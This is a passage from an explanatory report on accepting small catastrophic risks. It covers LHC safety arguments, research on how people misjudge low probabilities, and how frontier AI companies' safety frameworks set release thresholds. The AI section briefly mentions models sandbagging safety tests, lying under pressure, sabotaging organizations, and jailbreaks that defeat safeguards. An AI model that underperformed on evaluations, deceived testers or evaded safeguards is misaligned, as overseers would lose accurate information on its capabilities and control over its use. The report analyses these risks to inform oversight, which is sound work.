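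Ord and colleagues tested the 2008 case with their formula. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the chance of a flaw was 1 in 10,000, the risk of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They saw no good argument for a figure that low. One possible argument is that, besides a flaw, disaster would require extra dimensions of the right size and black holes that were stable, lost their electric charge and grew quickly. If each of these four conditions had a 1 in 10 chance, given the ones before it, the risk of disaster given a flaw would be 0.01%, and the expected loss would be about 65 lives. These inputs are guesses too, but they show that the LHC could pass the test.

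The LHC's years of operation without disaster since then provide little evidence against the slowest scenarios. Giddings and Mangano calculated that a stable black hole might take at least 300,000 years to consume the Earth, so the white dwarfs remain much better evidence.

### Making an estimate sturdier

A second, independent argument for safety can greatly reduce the chance that a flaw in the first one matters. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But two arguments can share a flaw, just as two aircraft computers can both fail if they share a power supply. If 1% of the flaws in one argument also affect the other, the chance that both are flawed rises to about 1 in 100,000.

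Sometimes a shared assumption makes a small risk estimate more trustworthy. A black hole would lose its charge through a process much like Hawking radiation, so if black holes could not evaporate, they would probably stay charged. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth, and the Earth's survival is evidence that they are harmless.

Natural experiments such as cosmic ray collisions are valuable because they do not require a complete theory, but they must match the planned experiment and leave observable evidence. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) points out that the Earth's survival is biased evidence, since people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. The survival of other planets and old stars avoids much of this bias, because people would still be here to notice if they had been destroyed.

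Tegmark and Bostrom corrected a flawed safety argument by using the Earth's late formation to estimate that the risk from accelerators is at most one in a trillion per year. Kent's *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* replied that this correction also contained a basic error, because if planets are destroyed at a constant rate after they form, the date the Earth formed provides no information about that rate.

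An estimate should also come with a distribution showing how likely higher values are. Even a bound needs a stated confidence level. Kent pointed out in a 2015 note that if the risk had been as high as the bounds Jaffe and colleagues gave, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. Applying the 95% standard used in the rule of three would triple those bounds.

Outside reviewers can catch what a project's own experts miss, as Kent did. For the LHC, at least four of the five people who wrote the 2008 safety report worked at CERN. CERN then had its Scientific Policy Committee, made up of 20 outside scientists, review the report. Five of them studied it in detail, and the committee endorsed it unanimously. The committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* did note that the white-dwarf argument would need more work before it could cover much more powerful colliders. But the reviewers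 were physicists, and their report did not discuss how much risk would be acceptable. Ord and colleagues recommend adding a "red team" to argue that the danger is real.

### Deciding when the estimate is mostly doubt

Even a careful review may leave a wide range of possible values for the risk. Suppose a team must keep the chance of catastrophe below 5 in a million, and its experts disagree as follows.

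| Possible risk | Chance that it is right | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 90% | 0.0009 in a million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% | 0.9 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1 in a million |

The team may proceed if it acts on the mean of 1.9 in a million, but it must stop if it acts on the 95% upper bound of 10 in a million.

The best argument for acting on the mean is that it weights every possibility by its likelihood and can be compared with the benefits of going ahead. Ord and colleagues argue that a risk is at least as bad as its expected loss, whether or not society is especially averse to large disasters. The drawback is that the answer may depend on a guess about the least understood possibility. More than half of this team's mean comes from the 1% row. If that 1% should be 5%, the mean exceeds the limit, and no data could show which figure is right.

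Kent would judge an upper bound on the risk by asking whether the team would proceed if the true risk were that high. This test puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead and gives them a reason to gather better evidence. But it can block a harmless and valuable project, and someone must still decide how pessimistic the assumptions behind the bound should be. Jaffe and colleagues warn that no limit on the risk is possible "if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions".

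A third approach is to drop the probability and require a large physical margin, as Konopinski's group did when it compared energy losses with gains. Jaffe and colleagues think theory can be trusted when it leaves a margin of many orders of magnitude. Other experts can check a margin without agreeing on made-up odds, and it protects against any error smaller than itself, but not against a mechanism the analysis left out. The 1999 margin against black holes was enormous, but the calculation assumed that space had only three dimensions. A margin also cannot show whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

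A margin is most convincing when scientists understand the mechanism well, and it should be backed by evidence that does not depend on the same theory. When they understand the mechanism poorly, a pessimistic bound is safer than a mean built from guesses, at least when the harm would be irreversible and the project can wait. The mean is most useful when there are records of how often similar estimates have failed. The physicists at Brookhaven calculated their bounds first and then called them safe. Kent recommends instead that, whichever rule applies, the acceptable risk be agreed well before the experiment, with the involvement of experts who have no stake in it.

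## How do people and organizations misjudge small probabilities?

Even a careful estimate can lead to a bad release decision if the people using it misjudge what a small probability means. Psychologists have found that people give rare events too much weight in some settings and too little in others, depending largely on how they learned the odds. In *High Stakes Decision Making*, Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues (2001) reviewed the research and concluded that high-stakes, low-probability choices are hard even for people using sophisticated tools such as decision analysis.

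This section uses the first section's example of a product team whose every release has a 0.5% chance of causing an accident that would kill 1,000 people. Most of the experiments involve small sums of money or imaginary scenarios, so applying their results to a real disaster takes some guesswork.

### Overweighting the odds on paper

*Prospect theory*, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people choose between gambles. A perfectly consistent gambler would multiply the value of each outcome by its probability. Under prospect theory, people multiply it by a *decision weight* instead. This weight is separate from their belief about the odds, so someone can know that a chance is 1% and still act as if it were larger.

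To measure these weights, Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, had 25 graduate students choose between gambles and sure amounts of money. They fitted the choices with a formula in which *p* is the probability and *w*(*p*) is its weight:

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. Lower values of γ raise the weight of small probabilities and reduce the weight of large ones. The median student had a γ of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For a 1% chance of a loss, 0.01^0.69 is about 0.042 and 0.99^0.69 is about 0.993, so

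*w*(0.01) ≈ 0.042 / (0.042 + 0.993)^(1/0.69) ≈ 0.04.

| Probability of a loss | Decision weight | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 8 |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 5 |
| 1% | 4% | 4 |
| 50% | 45% | 0.9 |

By this formula, people would treat the team's 0.5% risk like a 2.5% risk. They would also value a safeguard that cut the risk from 0.1% to zero about a quarter as much as one that cut it from 1% to 0.1%, although the first safeguard would prevent only a ninth as many disasters.

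The top two rows extend the curve beyond the data. Tversky and Kahneman tested no probability below 1% and reported a good fit only between 5% and 95%. Even at 1%, the amount of overweighting differed between losses. The median student considered a 1% chance of losing $400 as bad as a sure loss of $14, which is 3.5 times the expected loss, but a 1% chance of losing $200 only as bad as a sure loss of $3, which is 1.5 times the expected loss. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them.

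According to the Yale economist Barberis, the dominant view is that people give too much weight to a rare, extreme outcome if they are aware that it could happen. A team that has never seen its product fail may not be aware that it could fail catastrophically.

### Underweighting what rarely happens

People often learn odds from experience instead of reading them. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004), 100 students at the Technion in Israel made a series of choices between two options. Half read the outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabeled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to sample its outcomes before choosing one to play for real money.

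In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Among students who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who sampled outcomes instead. Across six such problems, the share of students choosing the option with the better average result differed between the groups by an average of 36 percentage points. Each difference was consistent with experience leading people to underweight rare events.

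Students who sampled outcomes from two buttons stopped early, after a median of 15 draws in total, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its true probability implied. All 12 students who saw too few 32-point losses took the gamble that carried them, compared with six of the other 13. Students also gave more weight to recent draws. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

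These results started a debate about whether people underweight rare events at all. Fox and Hadar objected in 2006 that the students might have given the right weight to everything they saw, but not seen the rare outcome often enough. The gap would then be due to sampling error, not psychological bias. Barron and Ursino (2013) describe this objection in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, but argue that sampling error does not explain all of the underweighting. The students' reliance on recent draws fits Barron and Ursino's view, since someone who weighed all the evidence equally would not favor the latest draws.

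The dispute matters less for a release team, because the team cannot press the button another thousand times. With a 0.5% chance of failure per release, the chance of seeing no failure in 100 releases is

0.995^100 ≈ 61%.

When the chance of catastrophe is well below 1% per release, most teams will reach their hundredth release without one. A team that judges by feel may then conclude that the risk is close to zero, when its record shows only that it is probably below 3%.

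An established release team seems more likely to underweight a rare catastrophe, as people do when they learn the odds from experience. Before a first release, the team has only a calculation, so it may well overweight the number. After dozens of clean releases, everyone remembers the team's record, but few people reread the estimate. NASA's managers were in this position before the Challenger accident, after 24 safe flights. The experiment is only suggestive for such teams, because its rare events had probabilities between 2.5% and 20% and the students were playing for cents.

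The same difference could lead a team and outsiders to disagree about a risk. Hertwig and colleagues describe a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about 1 child in 14,000. Parents read that figure, while most doctors have vaccinated many children and never seen a seizure. A regulator reading the team's report is in the parents' position and could find the risk alarming while the team finds it negligible, even if both accept the same estimate.

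### Telling tiny risks apart

People also have trouble telling one very small risk from another. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) described possible accidents at a chemical plant and varied the odds. The legal scholar Sunstein (2002) reports that people were willing to pay about the same insurance premium on average whether the risk was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. Results were similar for risks from 1 in 650 to 1 in 68,000.

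Each participant saw only one of the risks, and a number such as 1 in a million is hard to judge by itself. But seeing several risks together does not solve the problem. In a British survey that Sunstein cites, people would pay only 20% more to reduce their risk of serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000, although the first reduction is three times as large.

In an insurance experiment with large sums at stake, Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012) found that many participants treated a very unlikely loss as if its risk were zero and would pay nothing for cover, while many others would pay far more than the expected cost of the loss. An average describes hardly anyone in such a group, and a release board might split the same way. When the odds in the experiment were vague, worry had much more influence on what participants would pay than their own probability estimates did.

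An individual can often ignore a tiny risk without much harm, but an organization with many customers cannot. Sunstein notes that a risk of 1 in 500,000 deserves attention if 200 million people face it, which works out to 400 expected deaths.

Kunreuther and his co-authors found that people could judge differences between small probabilities if they had fairly rich context, especially descriptions of other accidents placed along the same probability scale. The team could therefore compare its 0.5% risk per release, or 1 in 200, with NASA's lower limit of 1 in 270 for losing a crew on a flight to the space station. It would also need other comparisons, including some with lower risks.

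Stating the risk over many trips or releases, instead of just one, can also help. Sunstein cites a study in which 90% of people who learned that a car trip carried a 0.00000025 chance of death said they would not wear a seat belt. Over 40,000 trips, roughly a lifetime of driving, that chance comes to 1%. When Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein gave people the lifetime figure in 1978, 39% said they would wear one. Similarly, a board may take the team's risk more seriously if it sees 9.5% over 20 releases instead of 0.5% for the next one.

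### Counting near misses as successes

A *near miss* is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but by luck did not. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate managers whose projects had ended in success, failure or a near miss. Participants rated the managers with near misses about as highly as the successful ones.

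In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same data on failures but told only one group about earlier near misses. That group made riskier choices. Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen described a version with NASA staff in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2011. Participants operated a simulated Mars rover and learned that a severe storm was 95% likely and would have a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. About three-quarters of those who knew the rover had survived earlier storms chose to drive on, compared with 13% of the others.

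A near miss can be evidence that a hazard is less dangerous than engineers thought. But if the 40% figure was reliable, surviving earlier storms did not make the next one safer. Most people in the near-miss group apparently felt safer anyway, which is how repeated near misses can lead to the normalization of deviance described in the section on NASA.

Counting near misses as successes also wastes information. Suppose ten of the team's first 100 releases had a near miss, and engineers think each one had a 1 in 20 chance of becoming a disaster. The estimated risk is then 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5% per release. If the team knew only that there had been no disasters, it could only rule out a risk above 3%. Drug regulators make the same kind of inference when they use Hy's law to estimate liver failures from milder injuries. The 1 in 20 figure is a judgment, but the team can examine each incident and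 debate the estimate.

How people describe a near miss affects what they do next. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes a 2012 study by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, which found that people underestimated the danger when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened had the opposite effect. Leaders can influence how people see these events. According to the trade magazine Design World, a study of NASA's uncrewed missions between 1989 and 2010 found that people recognized more anomalies as near misses when leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency. Because the study examined real missions, it is better evidence than a laboratory exercise, although the missions with safety-minded leaders may have differed in other ways.

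### Asking for a percentage or for odds

Estimates of small probabilities can depend heavily on how the question is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, which it reported in 2023 in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and also surveyed 912 college graduates. When it later asked people from the same sample to answer in the form "1 in X" instead of as a percentage, their median estimates fell by a factor of more than 500,000.

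| Event before 2100 | Median answer as a percentage | Median answer as odds |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The follow-up survey asked for odds instead of percentages and listed ten probabilities for comparison, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn will become US president. These examples may have lowered the answers. The percentage scale may also have raised the earlier answers, because people tend to think in whole numbers and the lowest one above zero is 1%. The survey cannot separate these effects or show which answer was closer to the truth, but it does show that most respondents had no stable estimate.

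Experts who have already thought about a risk may be less influenced by how the question is worded, but a release team can check this by asking its engineers for the probability both as a percentage and as "1 in X" odds. If they answer 0.5% to one question and 1 in 50,000 to the other, the team does not have an estimate it can compare with a limit.

The format of a probability also affects how large the risk seems. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20", and "1 in 20" as less risky than the same risk written with larger numbers, such as "5 in 100". It recommends stating risks below 1% as frequencies, and advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X. In a survey cited in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020), almost 30% of German and US participants could not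 say which of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 was the largest risk. A team comparing two designs would therefore do better to write "50 in 10,000 with the old design and 5 in 10,000 with the new one" than "1 in 200" and "1 in 2,000".

### What "very unlikely" means to different readers

Many risk reports avoid the choice of format by describing probabilities in words, which people can interpret very differently. In a 1951 intelligence estimate, the senior CIA analyst Sherman Kent and his colleagues agreed to call a Soviet bloc invasion of Yugoslavia a "serious possibility." Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor, but when he later asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

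Official definitions of phrases like "very unlikely" help only if readers use them. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, defines that phrase as a probability below 10%. Budescu, Por and colleagues tested such phrases in 24 countries in 2014 and found that people read them as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Readers came closer to the official meaning when each phrase appeared with a numerical range.

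Words seem to be especially misleading for rare harms. Under European rules, a "rare" side effect of a medicine affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 patients. In a 2004 study, Knapp, Raynor and Berry told people taking cholesterol drugs about the risk of pancreatitis. Those who read that it was "rare" put the chance at 18% on average, while those who read a number put it at 2.1%, which was still much too high.

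Misreading a probability does not always change a decision. *Words or Numbers?* (2025) compared the prices people set in an experiment when they were given odds in words or in numbers. Replacing 1% with "exceptionally unlikely" made no significant difference to prices, whereas replacing 50% with "about as likely as not" lowered them. But the estimate for the 1% case was imprecise, and an average can stay the same even when individual readers disagree widely.

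For a release board, the main danger is that members interpret the same phrase differently. If one member takes "very unlikely" to mean 5% and another takes it to mean 1 in 100,000, they can vote for the same release while accepting risks that differ by a factor of 5,000. The "low" and "very low" ratings that AI companies give their models, covered in a later section, could cause the same confusion.

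### Pressure inside the organization

An organization can misjudge a risk even if everyone in it understands the probability. Suppose a product has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe that would kill 1,000 people, and the team could halve that chance by delaying three months, at a cost of $10 million. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the delay is worth 0.0025 × 1,000 × $10 million, or $25 million, so the team should wait. But a manager who delays is certain to lose $10 million with no visible benefit, while one who ships on time will look right 99.5% of the time. The company may also not count most of the benefit if the people who would die are outsiders.

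Investigators found schedule pressure behind the failures of Challenger, Columbia and Starliner. These cases suggest that such pressure raises the risk of failure, but nobody knows by how much, because investigators rarely study projects that met tight deadlines safely.

Dividing responsibility makes it easier to miss a danger. Suppose five reviewers each have an 80% chance of catching a fatal flaw when working alone. If they work independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. If each relaxes because four others are checking, and their individual chance of catching it falls to 50%, the chance that all five miss it rises to about 3%, roughly 100 times higher. If they all rely on the same summary and it omits the flaw, adding reviewers does not help.

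Organizations can also overlook a risk when they divide it among teams. If ten teams each own a component with a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, each may reasonably regard its own share as negligible. The combined chance is about 1%, but no single team is responsible for it.

A numerical limit creates a different temptation. Suppose the limit is 0.5%, the honest estimate is 1.5%, and the estimate is the product of five uncertain inputs. Reducing each input by 20% gives

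1.5% × 0.8^5 ≈ 0.49%,

which passes. Every change could be defensible, and the analysts might make them in good faith. They are likely to recheck an estimate that fails and remove its most pessimistic assumptions, but to leave alone an estimate that passes. Rechecking is often right, because first estimates do tend to include cautious assumptions. It becomes misleading when nobody looks equally hard for optimistic ones.

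### How well the remedies work

A *reference class* is a group of similar past cases whose failure rate serves as a starting estimate. For example, earlier rockets had a failure rate of about 1 in 25, which was within a factor of three of the space shuttle's eventual failure rate. The shuttle managers' own estimate was wrong by a factor of about 1,500.

Reference classes can help estimate the risk of an accident that has never happened. *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (National Academies, 2022) describes a workshop at which a speaker recalled that insurers once had to price the risk of airliners colliding in midair before any had. A simple model gave an estimate of about 14% a year. Between 1955 and 2015, there were eleven collisions that each killed more than 100 people, a rate of about 18% a year. However, people remember such successes more readily than failures, and the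 estimate depends on the reference class chosen. For reactors, the estimated rate of core damage more than doubled depending on which accidents analysts counted.

In a controlled study within the Good Judgment Project, a series of forecasting tournaments, Chang, Chen and colleagues reported in 2016 that about an hour of training made forecasts 6% to 11% more accurate. The training combined reference classes with other methods, though, and most of the questions concerned ordinary political events. Philip Tetlock, who co-led the project, says good forecasters commit to specific numbers, according to Harvard Kennedy School. Others can then check those numbers, but checking takes a long time when the events are rare. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 200 independent disasters a 0.5% chance, one would be expected to happen on average, and there is a 37% chance that none will.

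In a *premortem*, a method devised by the psychologist Gary Klein, team members imagine that the release has already failed and each write down why. This lets people raise doubts they might otherwise keep to themselves. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the method in 2010 on 178 people assessing a university's plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than other kinds of critique did. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident, and the study didn't measure whether they found the plan's real flaws. A premortem takes only an hour or two, so this evidence is enough to make it worth doing, but a team should not lower its risk estimate because it held one.

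The closest evidence on limits fixed in advance comes from medicine. In 2015, Kaplan and Irvin examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Before 2000, when researchers did not have to register their main outcome beforehand, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit. Afterward, only two of 25 did. Other things also changed, including the standard of ordinary treatment, so registration may explain only part of the drop. Still, the drop suggests that people who choose their test after seeing the results tend to choose one they pass.

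Even if a team sets a limit in advance, it can still adjust the estimate, as in the example of the five inputs. The team would also have to settle the exposure unit, the method and how to handle disputed assumptions beforehand, and have someone with no stake in the launch date approve later changes. Otherwise it could end up like NASA in 2018, with several limits to choose from for the same spacecraft.

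*Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA* argues that a manager who sets a fixed limit on a chart of probability and consequence decides which disasters to accept, and that the organization then pays less attention to them. ALARP, the principle that risks should be kept as low as reasonably practicable, reduces this danger because it still applies to risks within the limit.

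## What residual risk do frontier AI safety frameworks allow?

Companies that build the most capable AI models use policies they write themselves, known as *frontier safety frameworks*, to decide whether to release them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies that had published one. In this section, a catastrophe is the worst outcome a company's framework is meant to prevent, which can mean about 100 deaths or a threat to human existence, depending on the company. None of the frameworks described here sets a maximum probability for a catastrophe, so outsiders have to infer from the wording how much residual risk each company accepts.

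### From capability to safeguard

In most frameworks, the company first describes a *capability threshold*, an ability that would make a catastrophe more likely if a model had it. One threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the ability to give meaningful help to a novice who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon. The company then tests whether its models are near the threshold, for example by comparing how well people plan laboratory work with and without a model's help.

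If a model reaches the threshold, the company must add safeguards before releasing it. These include *classifiers*, programs that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. The company must also have secured the model's *weights*, the numbers that store what it has learned, against theft, because a thief could run the model without any classifiers.

This design lets a company act without estimating the odds of a disaster that has never happened. Testers can observe what a model does, but not how many people would misuse it or how often they would succeed. But under this design, nobody states how much risk remains. Suppose a model without safeguards would have a 5% chance per year of enabling a catastrophe. Safeguards that stop 90% of attempts would leave a risk of about 0.5%, and safeguards that stop 99% would leave about 0.05%. Either set could satisfy OpenAI's requirement for "robust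 and effective" safeguards.

The tests can also miss a capability. OpenAI is studying *sandbagging*, in which a model performs worse in a safety test than it would in real use. Testers who cannot overcome this are told to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, originally required its tests to raise an alarm well before a model reached a threshold. It set this buffer at a sixfold increase in computing power, adjusted for better methods. In October 2024 it replaced the buffer with informal forecasts, because it thought the science of testing was too immature to show how large a buffer should be.

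### What six companies promise

The table gives the main terms of six frameworks, with the date of each version.

| Company | Harm to prevent | Test for adequate safeguards | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | The most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" | A "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely (a recommendation to the whole industry) | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
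| OpenAI (April 2025) | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | "Severe harm", with no figure | A safety case showing that the risk is acceptable | Internal governance councils |
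| Meta (February 2025) | Large-scale, devastating and possibly irreversible harm to humanity | A remaining risk no higher than "moderate" | Senior leaders |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Large-scale harm to public safety or national security | A remaining risk no higher than "medium" | Executive officers or their delegates |
| xAI (August 2025) | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure | Mainly scores on specified tests | The company assigns a "risk owner" to each area |

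The companies disagree about how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic or severe. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would count an attack that killed 200 people as a catastrophe, but the same attack would fall below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the worst risks would get enough attention, and that its other safety work covers smaller harms.

The tests for adequate safeguards in frontier safety frameworks depend on words such as "sufficiently", "acceptable" and "moderate" rather than numbers, and the company that writes the framework decides what those words mean. Britain's "gross disproportion" test has no number either, but it isn't necessarily weak, because courts and regulators can overrule a plant's owner on what it means.

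OpenAI sets two capability thresholds. A *High* capability significantly increases an existing danger, and the company must have safeguards in place before it releases the model. A *Critical* capability creates a new kind of danger, and the company must have safeguards during development as well. OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. This is one of the firmest stopping rules in any of the frameworks, but OpenAI can lift the halt by writing a safeguard standard and judging that it has met it.

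According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023. The company was still applying the existing thresholds in September, when its *Path to Astra* announced the first model it had rated Critical. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that a safety case should ideally come before any further large-scale training of the company's frontier models. It called this an aspiration and acknowledged that such arguments would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors.

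### Anthropic's plans and its recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four thresholds. For each, it separately sets out what Anthropic plans to do and what the company thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its current classifiers, access controls and security | Show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
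| A model can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19 | Extend those protections to more uses and advise governments on detecting such threats | Show the same for well-funded teams, probably with security that can resist most operations by leading state hackers |
| A model has enough access and ability that it could sabotage an important organization | Report on its models' abilities, behavior and monitoring | Show that models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely |
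| Models can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, AI research | Log and analyze all critical development work, and pursue ambitious security research | Show that no user, employee or model is likely to cause a catastrophe |

The two columns differ least for the less advanced dangers. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendations for the first and third thresholds, but does not guarantee it. Its promise is weakest for automated research, because it says it cannot guarantee by itself how safe such advanced AI will be. Anthropic thinks all the other threats could develop very quickly at this threshold.

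How much added risk the phrase "significantly more likely" allows also depends on the starting risk. Suppose the chance that small groups will cause a biological catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 a year without the model and 10% higher with it. The model then adds a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. If the starting risk were 1 in 100, the same 10% increase would add 1 in 1,000. Anthropic does not say whether a 10% increase is significant, or whether the answer depends on the starting risk.

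Anthropic publishes a *Risk Report* every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones, in which it must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Weighing benefits against risks is closer to how a medicine regulator decides than to setting a risk limit for reactors. The company also assesses its activities as a whole rather than one release at a time, which makes it harder to overlook many small risks that add up. It still publishes shorter analyses when it releases a significantly more capable model.

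The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, approve each report and any release plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. At least 200 employees see the full report. Outside review is required only if the trust asks for it, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information.

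### Numbers that do not limit the risk

The numbers in some frameworks measure a model's performance rather than the chance of catastrophe. In its August 2025 framework, xAI set two "risk acceptance criteria" for release. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. On MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure, it must lie less than half the time.

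On a test of 200 restricted questions, a model could give up to nine answers and still pass. The score does not say how likely a catastrophe is, because that also depends on how many people try to misuse the model and how capable they are. Suppose 5% of malicious groups get the help they need, and 1% of those go on to cause a catastrophe. With ten groups trying each year, the expected number of catastrophes is

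10 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.005,

or a 0.5% chance per year. With 1,000 groups, the expected number is 0.5 and the chance of at least one is about 39%. The model's test score is the same in both cases.

A low score may also be falsely reassuring if users can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 60 times would have a 95% chance of getting at least one. Real attempts are not independent, since a classifier may block every version of a question and the company may ban the user. But an attacker who finds a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that defeats the safeguards, may get nearly every answer. A test score is a useful minimum standard for a model's behavior, and outsiders can check it more easily than a word like "sufficiently". But it would limit the risk of catastrophe only if xAI also showed how the score relates to that risk.

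OpenAI and Anthropic set numerical thresholds for how much AI speeds up AI research. A model meets one of OpenAI's Critical thresholds if it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, where automation is plausibly the main cause. In Anthropic's example, AI's effective scale normally grows ninefold in a year, so doubling the rate would mean two years of progress in one, or 81-fold growth.

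Even a numerical threshold can be hard to apply. Anthropic reworded this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it specified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were merely offsetting a slowdown from other causes. It said the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build, while it assessed that its newest released model had not. A company can reasonably revise a threshold as evidence comes in, but if its models are getting close, it needs to show that the change did not simply make the threshold easier to stay under.

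### Marginal and absolute risk

A company can measure the risk from a new model against a world without AI, or against a world where its rivals' models are already available. The second comparison gives the model's *marginal risk*, the amount it adds to the existing risk.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) assesses two kinds of risk for each threat. The first is the marginal risk that Anthropic's systems add to that from other developers' systems. The second is what Anthropic calls *absolute risk*, the risk across the whole industry if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's.

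Suppose two developers have already released models with weak safeguards, and those models carry a 2% chance per year of enabling a catastrophe. A third company is about to release a similar model. It could use strong safeguards or copy its rivals' weak ones.

| | Strong safeguards | Weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk before the release | 2% | 2% |
| Yearly risk after the release | 2.05% | 2.1% |
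| Marginal risk | 0.05 points | 0.1 points |
| Yearly risk if all three companies did the same (absolute risk) | 0.15% | 2.1% |

The marginal risk is small whether the company's safeguards are weak or strong, because most people who want to misuse a model can already use another one. But the absolute risk is 14 times higher with weak safeguards, because it measures what would happen if everyone did the same as the company.

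Absolute risk in this sense is a useful test of a company's practices, but it does not measure the risk the public currently faces, which in the example is over 2% even if the third company is careful. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic uses the term differently, to mean the risk from each threat that remains after its own safeguards. This is the ordinary meaning of residual risk.

The policy requires Anthropic to admit when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if their marginal risk is small. If it decides that the industry-wide risk is high but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If that argument is a major reason for the decision, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report.

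Companies can compare a model's risk against several baselines. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, lists human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. According to the brief, absolute risk is hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare, depend heavily on context and leave little data.

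A single framework can use more than one baseline. OpenAI judges help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, but it also has a clause that takes rivals' current models into account. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers do not consistently specify whether their baseline includes existing AI models. If the baseline does include them, small increases can add up to a large risk. Twenty releases that each add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk would together add two points, although each increase would look minor compared with the previous release. The NRC can at least compare the combined risk from reactor changes with a figure for the plant's total risk.

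### If a rival releases first

Some companies allow themselves to relax their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium risk".

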